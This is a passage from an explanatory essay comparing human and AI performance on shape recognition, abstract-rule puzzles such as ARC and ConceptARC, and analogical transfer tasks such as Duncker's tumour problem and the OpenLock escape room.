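However, mixed pictures measure how much a network relies on shape relative to texture, and this balance can change without any gain in ability. Suppose a network classifies 30 of 100 pictures by shape and 60 by texture, so that shape accounts for 33% of those 90 answers. If further training makes it stop using most textures, it might classify the same 30 pictures by shape and only 10 by texture. The share of shape answers rises to 75%, although the network recognizes no more shapes than before. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden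 Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes this objection to tests of this type.

Counting how many shapes a network gets right avoids the problem. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) did this for five leading networks. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and no shading to suggest depth, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87% of trials when told to judge by shape, and the texture in 56% when told to judge by texture.

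The comparison was uneven, because people received an instruction and the networks could not. But an instruction can only change which cue a learner reports. Even if the networks' correct texture answers counted as correct shape answers, their total would be only 61%, well short of the people's 87%. People had weaknesses too, scoring 56% on texture.

Recognizing a shape also involves seeing how its parts fit together. If someone cuts up a horse's silhouette and puts the legs and head in the wrong places, the parts are still there, but the whole no longer looks like a horse. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, tested this with animal silhouettes and altered versions that kept the local features but disrupted their arrangement. They concluded that deep networks lacked the sensitivity to arrangement typical of human vision.

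### Two hundred networks and a cat made of crosses

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to a news agency report on cash.ch, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. Some images were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without a visible outline. In another set, many small objects filled the picture side by side, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the typical outline.

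No network reproduced the human pattern of recognition across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue. Networks trained on images with accompanying text came much closer to people overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People could still name the objects and animals easily, but most of the networks failed, often labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail".

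The silhouettes are better evidence than the crosses about what the networks can do. A surface covered in crosses does look something like chain mail, and a network that has to give one label must base it on either the object's outline or the pattern inside it. In the experiment, the networks usually used the pattern. A black silhouette has no pattern to compete with the outline, so lower scores on silhouettes suggest a difficulty with outlines themselves, or with a type of picture that is rare among the training photographs.

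Current systems can recognize some silhouettes. Inside Government (2026) describes research by Katherine Storrs and Gene Tang, who gave AI tools tests like those a neurologist might give a stroke patient. The tools recognized a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette, but had trouble with other pictures.

The press accounts of the *iScience* study do not name the networks or give their scores. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) mentions more than 200 networks in total and "dozens" of the best models in the comparison with people. These accounts support a claim about the direction of the gap, but not about its size or how the newest models compare with older ones.

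### Is the limit structural?

In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, a news article about the same study, Voss (2026) calls the weakness structural and says that more data or larger models would not remove it. But Voss also traces the weakness to how developers train networks, which they can change. ABC Color quotes a more modest statement from He herself, who says that current vision models do not fully resemble people, even though they have learned from an enormous number of photographs that people took.

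A failure shared by 200 networks may come from their architecture or from something else they have in common, such as the kind of photographs they were trained on. In ordinary photographs an animal's outline and fur nearly always appear together, so a network that relies on fur loses little accuracy during training. To tell whether the architecture or the photographs cause the failure, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different kinds of pictures and different architectures on the same pictures.

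In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feedforward convolutional networks rely on texture because of their architecture. His argument covers only this family of networks, in which information passes through the layers once, from first to last. He argues that more data will not fix the problem and that networks need new designs that combine information from the whole image. Kayyam works at BrainChip, which develops AI chips, so he may have an interest in new designs.

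Geirhos and colleagues' retraining experiment seems to contradict Kayyam, since their networks switched from texture to shape without any change of architecture. He could reply that the networks may only have learned to ignore texture, as in the example of the 30 shapes above. Work on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is harder for him to dismiss. Neuroscientists had traditionally assumed that joining small pieces of visual information into a larger contour requires feedback between layers. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that researchers chose AlexNet because it has no feedback, and expected it to fail, but it succeeded. But joining up a contour is only part of recognizing an object, so the result shows that one supposed obstacle can be overcome without refuting the rest of Kayyam's argument.

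Other architectures do better at taking in whole shapes. The 2025 work on visual anagrams used sets of pictures built from identical patches, arranged to show a different object in each picture. A network that only counts local features cannot tell these pictures apart. DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2 scored highest. All three are vision transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other part within a single layer. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and the other two learned to match images with text.

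This result need not conflict with the *iScience* study, in which networks trained with text lost their advantage when only the overall shape remained. The anagram test compares networks with one another, so the highest-scoring network can still do worse than people. Together, the two results suggest that the ability varies a good deal among networks, which would be surprising if a fixed limit applied to all of them.

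In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks highly fragmented black-and-white pictures of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that people remained accurate even when as little as 35% of the outline was visible, while many networks made frequent mistakes or guessed. Only networks trained on huge image collections and then adapted to the task came close to people. People also tended to group fragments that pointed in the same direction, and some networks trained to do the same performed better. The researchers think people acquire this ability through experience, which makes it more plausible that training could correct the networks' weakness.

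A model's architecture also affects its robustness. The Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes* describes tests in which researchers removed parts of a model for recognizing three-dimensional shapes to find out which ones its behaviour depended on. The critical part was hierarchical abstraction, which encouraged the model to combine information from across the entire shape and made its behaviour more robust and more like that of people. Both training and architecture can therefore narrow the gap between models and people, and the evidence does not support the idea of a limit on neural networks in general.

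AligNet, a project published in *Nature* in November 2025, tried a different repair, retraining vision models on human judgments of similarity. These judgments contain information that labels lack. The label "cat" only separates cats from everything else, but a person comparing three pictures can indicate that a cat is more like a dog than a lorry. A model that has learned this might make less drastic mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. But similarity judgments do not directly teach a model to recognize outlines, and a model could match them well while still mistaking a cat outline filled with crosses for chain mail.

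### Moving a model to a new site

Experimenters in a laboratory choose one distortion at a time, but moving a model to a new place can change the light, background, camera and mix of species all at once. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a 2026 article in *PLOS Biology* by researchers at the University of Exeter, is about this problem. According to Geekweek Interia's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, the researchers warn that a model's accuracy can fall sharply in a new environment, often without its users noticing.

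Thomas O'Shea-Wheller, one of the researchers, blames the usual tests. A model trained on stock photographs of cats will do well on other stock photographs of cats, but that does not mean it can find cats in the wild. He objects to claims, based on such test sets, that the latest models match people across very broad situations.

A test can miss the problem. Suppose ecologists train a network on pictures from ten automatic cameras, and nearly all the foxes pass the one beside a stream. The network may learn to answer "fox" whenever there is water in the background. If the ecologists set aside a random tenth of the pictures for testing, the shortcut will also work on those, because they come from the same ten cameras. Setting aside all the pictures from three of the cameras instead is more likely to expose the shortcut.

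The network's stated confidence may not give a warning either. Katie Murray, also quoted by Geekweek Interia, says that AI has trouble with things it has not met before but will not necessarily tell the user so. The way many networks compute their answers helps to explain this. The last layer produces a raw score $z_i$ for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

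$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network's only labels are fox, badger and deer, and it is shown a pine marten. If the raw scores are 6, 2 and 1, the network gives "fox" a probability of about 98%. The formula that converts scores to probabilities compares the labels only with one another, so one label can get a probability close to 100% even if none of them fits. A person who doesn't know martens might also say "fox", but can answer "I don't know" without needing a separate label for that answer.

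O'Shea-Wheller concludes that the only reliable way to find out how well a model will work is to test it in the specific situation where people will use it. Learning theory supports this conclusion, since the guarantees described earlier cover only new cases from the same distribution. By the bound given earlier, 400 labelled pictures from the new site would be enough to estimate a single finished model's accuracy there to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The pictures would have to be independent of one another, unlike 400 frames of the same fox.

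## Abstraction: finding the rule behind a few examples

Abstraction means forming a concept or rule from a few examples, whereas a network that spots foxes at a new site is applying a concept it already has. The best-known test of abstraction is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Models did badly on these puzzles for years but now solve nearly all of them, so researchers have started to examine which rules the models use to reach the right answers.

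### The grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle consists of a few demonstrations and one test grid. Each demonstration shows a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to the test grid. Grids measure up to 30 cells on each side and use up to ten colours, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

In one puzzle, the rule is that every group of fewer than three touching cells of the same colour turns green and everything else stays the same. A solver has to see touching cells as one object and count them. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only this sort of basic knowledge, which psychologists think people acquire very early in life. It covers objects, numbers, simple geometry, spatial relations and the idea that things can have goals. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations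 of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe one more assumption, that when a simple combination of these ideas fits the demonstrations, it is a better description than a complicated one.

People see the puzzles as pictures, but language models usually get them as text, with each grid written as rows of digits in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The digits are only labels, so their numerical values should not matter.

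In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) explain that Chollet thought a large enough system could pass the benchmarks of 2019 without real understanding. He wanted to measure intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Each puzzle therefore has a new rule and only a few examples of it.

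### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Scores on the original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024. In that year's competition, which offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, the best open-source entry reached 53.5%. The leading entries used test-time training, adjusting a network's weights on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 88%, at about $4,500 per puzzle.

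ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, many of which take several steps or depend on context. The table gives some leading scores in percent.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best open-source competition entry | 53.5 | – |
| Late 2024 | o3 preview, high effort | 88 | – |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6 |
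| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 68.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 |

The December 2025 scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. It also verified the July scores, which appear in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the best result at any effort setting. The competition entries had to run on a small budget, so their scores do not show what was possible at the time. The 2025 winner cost about $0.20 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

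The models may have already seen some of the test puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, acknowledges a risk of leakage for the 120 "semi-private" puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation has not published them but has sent them to companies' servers to test commercial models.

Vahdati and colleagues noticed that scores fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whatever the approach. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining known steps into new rules. The newer scores do not fit that reading, because Claude Opus 5 loses only 7 points between the versions and GPT-6 Astra 3.5. Even in the survey's own figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The systems of 2025 did struggle with longer rules, but the limit was not a lasting one. (ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, replaces the grids with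 interactive games.)

### The rules behind the answers

A correct grid does not show how the solver got it. Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell from the letter-string dispute, therefore collected rules as well as grids in a study they revised in October 2026. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tasks in total. The puzzles are easier than those in ARC, and the intended rule is usually clear because each puzzle centres on a single concept.

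The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model got the puzzles as digits or as images, with or without being able to run Python code, and had to return a finished grid and a rule in words. The human data came from the original ConceptARC study, whose participants saw images, drew their answers in an editor and described their rules. The comparison counts only first attempts.

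With text input, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people looking at images. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, although Claude's score rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are included.

Beger and colleagues then classified the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it used the concept the designers had in mind, and unintended if it fitted every demonstration in some other way. A rule that did not fit the demonstrations was incorrect, though the grid that came with it could still be right. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. The table shows the percentage of rules in each category, counting only those that accompanied correct grids. The models received the tasks as text and could use Python.

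| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Most of the difference comes from unintended rules. In this run, o3 used Python and scored 75.6%. Without Python, it scored 77.1%, but the share of unintended and incorrect rules was about 32%.

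With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. None of them got more than 7% of the grids right without Python, and the best result with it was o3's 29.2%. But o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks, and Gemini stated it on 23.5% while getting only 5.8% of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could state the right rule and still produce the wrong grid. Switching from text to images lowered o3's accuracy by 46 points, but the share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule fell by only 17 points, from about 57%.

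### Two rules that fit the same examples

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Claude found this rule. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, used the colour codes to break ties, and removed the first two shapes on the list. Its rule fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit the demonstrations.

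A simplified version, with invented grids, shows how Gemini's rule can seem right. Each row lists the shapes in one grid from top to bottom, with their colour codes and sizes.

| | Shapes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red (2), 3 cells; green (3), 6 cells; blue (1), 4 cells | red, blue | red, blue |
| Demonstration 2 | blue (1), 5 cells; green (3), 5 cells; red (2), 5 cells | blue, red | blue, red |
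| Test | green (3), 6 cells; blue (1), 3 cells; red (2), 4 cells | green, red | blue, red |

In Demonstration 1, the two smallest shapes happen to be at the top and bottom. In Demonstration 2, all the shapes are the same size, and the two with the lowest colour codes happen to be at the top and bottom. The rules give different answers only in the test, where the largest shape is at the top. Someone looking at a picture would be unlikely to think of Gemini's tie-breaker, because the colours they see have no numerical order.

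An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver must return the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude looked for the rarest colour codes and returned the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for a strip coded 2, 5, 8, but for 5, 2, 8 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

Whether such a rule is a failure depends on how it is judged. It fits all the evidence the solver had, just as "dark means ripe" fitted the shopper's dozen Hass avocados. Beger and colleagues do not consider unintended rules incorrect, only different from the ones people would use. Chollet prefers simpler rules, which favours the intended one, but what is simple depends on how the solver represents the puzzle. A program that receives a table of digits can easily sort the numbers, but it would have to recognise objects before "remove the top object" became a simple rule.

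The test grids give a more practical standard. The published percentages imply that o3 stated an unintended rule on about 137 of the 480 text tasks and got the grid wrong on 61 of them, or 45%. When it stated the intended rule, it got the grid wrong on about 11 of 275 tasks, or 4%. The answer key follows the intended rule, so any other rule can at best produce the same answers. But the result shows how often rules that agree on every demonstration give different answers on the next grid.

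Some of the rules that Beger and colleagues classed as unintended seem quite general. For example, in a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to change a magenta cell if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers treat this rule as a substitute for the idea of containment, though it is also close to a mathematical definition of "outside" and would work for shapes of many sizes and positions.

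To find out which of two rules a solver is using, an experimenter needs a test grid on which the rules give different answers. An ordinary new grid may not do this. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by its low density, meaning it filled little of the rectangle around it. That shortcut would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too. To detect it, the experimenter has to guess the shortcut and design a grid on which it fails.

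Changing the colour codes can break a rule that uses them. If red had the code 7 in Demonstration 2, Gemini's rule would remove blue and green and would no longer fit, although the picture would look the same to a person.

Beger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2, a newer model, by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5%. They conclude that the model relied too much on the usual digits, probably because its training included ARC puzzles. But a grid of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because the grids would still use the usual digits. The model kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so it cannot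 have relied on the digits for most of its answers there.

### From rules to competence

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can overestimate a model's competence at humanlike abstraction. One objection is that people saw pictures while the models got digits, and people given tables of digits might take the same shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models relied on scores from the same digit format.

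In their own data, 30% of the correct grids o3 produced from images still came with unintended or incorrect rules, so the digits in the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. This check is only partial, because o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and it sometimes misread the image.

The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers could not classify 18.8% of the human rules for correct grids, which were missing or unclear. Leaving these out raises the share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people can describe an intended rule vaguely, but the true gap between humans and o3 could be well below 20 points.

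The gap also looks smaller over all the tasks. With text and Python, o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule 55% of the time. People did so between 54% and 68% of the time, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted. Nobody collected rules for the grids that people got wrong, so a full comparison is impossible.

The rule a person or model states may not be the one they used. o3's stated rules matched its grids in 98% of the text tasks, but it could have reached those grids in another way. The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single odd rule is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot find the intended one.

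The study supports the narrower conclusion that, in 2025, models that scored about as well as people on text were more likely to use rules that people would not have chosen. But the models stated the intended rule for most of the grids they got right, so they did not lack these concepts altogether.

Beger and colleagues did not collect rules from the models of 2026, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. If unintended rules failed 45% of the time on ARC-AGI-1, as o3's did on ConceptARC, a model that gets only 1.5% of the puzzles wrong could be using them on at most about 3% of puzzles. This estimate is rough because a stronger model might find unintended rules that work more often, and some of its success may come from training on similar puzzles.

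### Which people to compare with

Vahdati and colleagues give human performance on ARC as 100% in one table and call it "near-perfect" elsewhere. But they also report that the average participant in tests of ARC-AGI-2 solved 60% of the puzzles, while panels of experts solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* mentions two testers who scored 97% and 98%, while Beger and colleagues cite a much larger study by LeGris and colleagues, in which people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

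These figures are compatible because they measure different things. ARC Prize checked that at least two people had solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which shows that the puzzles are solvable. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is more than 99%. A group can therefore solve nearly every puzzle even if its average member fails 40% of them.

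A single model's score should be compared with the average score for individual people. On that comparison, models passed people on ARC-AGI-1 with the o3 preview and on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026. The results of a group of people should be compared with the combined results of several models. On ConceptARC, at least one person found the intended rule for 476 of the 480 tasks. Between them, the three models found it for 454 when working from text, although far more people than models took part.

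The human average also depends on which puzzles people are given and how many attempts they get. Vahdati and colleagues say that people averaged 77% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, citing the same study from which Beger and colleagues take their 64%. The 77% figure probably belongs to the easier training puzzles. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that study solved 59.9% of the training puzzles on the first attempt and 76.2% within three.

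Ahn and colleagues ran two experiments with 75 of the training puzzles, a set they call the Cognitive Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (CogARC). Forty people recruited through a university job board, with an experimenter present on a video call, solved 89.5% of the puzzles within three attempts. Another 220 people working online without supervision solved 80.1%. The online group's first-attempt average was only about 63%, even after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer. ARC's usual scoring allows two attempts, so none of these figures matches it exactly.

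### What human mistakes reveal

Ahn and colleagues also recorded every change that people made to their grids. Many people who got a puzzle wrong submitted exactly the same wrong grid, although they could fill the cells however they liked and even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colourings. In a puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer on their first attempt, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers.

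Random slips would not produce this agreement. In the puzzle about turning small groups green, most people who made a common mistake went straight to their answer, making about as few changes as people who got it right. They had apparently settled on a wrong rule and applied it carefully. Ahn and colleagues attribute such mistakes to inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some rules over others. These biases let people learn from two or three examples, but they can also lead many people to the same wrong rule.

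People and models may tend to go wrong in different ways. Some of the rules people commonly gave were intuitive but did not strictly fit the demonstrations. In the ConceptARC run with text and Python, 52% of o3's wrong grids came from rules that fitted every demonstration but relied on some accidental feature.

Each puzzle had a different rule, and practice with the format evidently did not make the next rule easier to find. Over a session of up to two hours, the online participants started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were tired.

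For people, the difficulty of a CogARC puzzle depended on the complexity of its rule and had almost nothing to do with the size of its grid. Models seem more sensitive to how much they have to write. On ConceptARC's counting puzzles, which often have very small answers, o3 scored 80% when given the grids as text, and people scored 61%. On puzzles that involve removing stray cells and reproducing the rest, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Part of this gap may be because people could copy the original grid with a button and then edit it, whereas the models had to write out every cell.

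## Transfer: using old knowledge in a new environment

Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so solving one gives a person or a model little to reuse on the next. Outside such tests, a new problem often has the same structure as an old one, and the hard part is noticing this. Decades before language models existed, psychologists tested people on such problems and found that they often missed the shared structure.

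### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays would harm neither. The doctor must find a way to destroy the tumour with the rays and spare the tissue. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their combined strength is high only where they meet.

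Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but each has mines that a large force would set off. He splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so they all arrive together. The table shows how many students then thought of the converging rays.

| What the students had before the problem | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
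| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| The fortress story memorized with two unrelated stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The same three stories, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| Only the fortress story, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The same 17 students, after a hint | 76% |

The hint said only that an earlier story might help. Among students who memorized three stories, those without the hint remembered the fortress story as well as those with it, but 12 of the 15 said they had not thought to use any of the stories. They could presumably have applied what they knew, but did not recognize that it was relevant.

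Several of these groups were small, but the pattern has held up. In Pedone's (2001) summary of the 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% found it once they got the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

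People can also transfer a bad idea. In another experiment, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, 42% later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the other students. Spreading the rays out over time would not work, because they would still affect the tumour and the tissue equally.

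Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, suggest why several examples help people more than one does. Comparing two stories apparently leads people to form a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution that leaves out story-specific details such as armies and rays.

### What an analogy carries over

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed rules for what people carry from one situation to another. The theory divides knowledge into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation connects two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it".

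Suppose someone hears that an atom is like the solar system. She matches the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. She drops the attributes, so she does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow. Then she carries over relations by putting in the new objects:

$$\text{ATTRACTS}(\text{sun},\text{planet}) \;\to\; \text{ATTRACTS}(\text{nucleus},\text{electron})$$

People do not carry over every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people transfer only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass is connected to attraction and orbit, but temperature is not. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

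One of Gick and Holyoak's results fits this theory well. They wrote a second story with the same fortress, roads and division of the army, but the general wanted to put on an impressive parade. With a hint, 49% of students who read the parade story found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those who read the attack story. The objects and movements were almost the same, but in the parade story the general's reasons no longer matched the doctor's. According to Gentner (2025), researchers now generally agree that people draw analogies by lining up relations.

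These rules apply once someone compares two situations. Most of the students who weren't given a hint never made the comparison, so a test of transfer has to measure noticing an old structure separately from applying it.

### Seven levers and a door

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can carry a causal structure from one room to another. It used OpenLock, a virtual escape room with seven levers and a locked door. Four of the levers matter and the other three never move. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and tries the door, and then the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open the door.

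The four working levers follow one of two patterns. In a common-cause room, lever A releases B, C and D, and pushing any of those three unlocks the door. The solutions are A–B, A–C and A–D. In a common-effect room, A, B and C each release D, so the solutions are A–D, B–D and C–D. The positions and colours of the levers change between rooms, so remembering "start at the lower left" doesn't help a player in the next room. The rule "the first lever is always the same" still works in every common-cause room.

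Xiang and colleagues had four models play a single room described in text, then started new runs in which the prompt also listed all three solutions from an earlier room with the same structure. Their human results come from *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018). The table gives the average number of attempts.

| | No earlier room | After an earlier room or rooms | Change |
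|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −18% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +11% (not significant) |

Experience also helped people earlier than it helped the models. People with experience found their first solution in 4.99 attempts on average, down from 8.97, while none of the models found its first solution in significantly fewer attempts. Gemini and DeepSeek did improve on the second solution, which took Gemini 1.13 further attempts instead of 3.30 and DeepSeek 5.57 instead of 7.52.

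Xiang and colleagues conclude that people use an abstract schema from their first move in a new room, whereas models have to solve the room once before they can connect the old solutions to the new levers. They call this "a fundamental limitation" of current models and say that models differ from people in kind, not in scale or data.

The speed with which Gemini found a second solution is better evidence of abstraction than this conclusion suggests. After finding that A–B opens the door, Gemini should keep A and change the second lever in a common-cause room, but keep B and change the first lever in a common-effect room. The first solution alone does not show which kind of room it is in. Gemini nearly always found another solution on its next try when it had the earlier room's solutions, and took three times as long without them. It must therefore have carried over something about the earlier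 room's structure, even though the levers were now in different places.

### Is the limitation fundamental?

The people had far more experience than the models. Edmonds and colleagues tested 240 students in groups of 40. Those in the transfer groups solved six simpler rooms themselves, each with three working levers, before entering the room with four. The models got a written list of solutions from one room. Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that people learn little they can apply elsewhere from one example and more from several, so people who had only read such a list might not have found their first solution any faster either.

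The six rooms also gave people practice with the controls and with the way a locked lever wastes a move, so the drop from 20.66 to 13.85 attempts includes the benefit of this practice. Edmonds and colleagues separated that benefit from knowledge of the structure by training some students on one structure and testing them on the other. Students whose training matched the test needed fewer attempts in both kinds of room, so people do transfer the structure. But the human figures that Xiang and colleagues use do not show how much of the gain came from this transfer.

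The models also started ahead of people, which left them less scope to improve. Finding three combinations takes at least three attempts, so Gemini could have saved at most 6.08 attempts and people 17.66. Gemini saved 29% of its maximum and people saved 39% of theirs, a smaller gap than the 19% and 33% they saved as shares of all attempts. Gemini needed 4.75 attempts to find its first solution without any earlier room, slightly fewer than people needed after six rooms.

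However, Gemini could still have found its first solution faster. Suppose a player knows that the room has a common cause and can tell the four working levers by their colour, as the students could. The player pushes two of them in the first attempt. If the first push is the right one, any second lever unlocks the door. If only the second lever moves, the player can open the door on the next attempt. If neither moves, two candidates remain, and the player succeeds on the second or third attempt. Each of the four levers is equally likely to be the one that comes first, so the average is

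$$\frac{1+2+2+3}{4} = 2$$

The average for a common-effect room is also two. If the models could identify the working levers as easily, Gemini's high starting point doesn't fully explain why it didn't find its first solution any sooner.

The results for Claude and DeepSeek are uncertain. Claude's percentage saving was almost as large as Gemini's, but its runs varied so much that chance could explain it (p = 0.09). A non-significant result from 60 runs does not show that Claude transferred nothing.

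Xiang and colleagues also argue that the models lack an abstract idea of cause because, unlike people, they did better with one structure than the other. GPT-5.2 solved every common-cause room but only 67% of common-effect rooms, while Claude did better on common-effect rooms. But Edmonds and colleagues found that people were uneven too. Students needed significantly more attempts in common-effect rooms, both in the transfer test and, among those who had no transfer training, in the last of five rooms. The comparison by Xiang and colleagues shows only a small, non-significant difference in the same direction.

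Two other differences affect the comparison between people and models. Edmonds and colleagues left out 15 people who had not completed a single room, which makes the human results look somewhat better. The students also saw the room on a screen, whereas the main results for the models come from text. When the models received only images, GPT-5.2 needed 27.55 attempts, many more than people did. Gemini still solved every room, in 10 to 12 attempts.

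Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may partly reflect how models learn from examples in a prompt. Their experiment also did not vary model size or training data, so larger models or more training data might still help. The four models tested, all from late 2025, were given solutions from a single room and did not use them well in their first moves. An experimenter could test whether people differ by having people and models play the same six small rooms or read the same list. Rooms with more levers would leave the models more to gain.

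Machines had done far worse on this task in the 2018 experiment. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, got 300 attempts per room and went through its training rooms 100 times. It still failed to form a useful abstraction across rooms, and in rooms with four working levers it got worse as training went on.

### Scoring the speed of learning

OpenLock counts attempts because a player who understands the structure should need fewer of them. Chollet (2019) applies the same idea across tasks by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If one player reaches a certain standard at a game after an hour and another reaches it after a million practice games, they are equally skilled, but the first learned much more efficiently.

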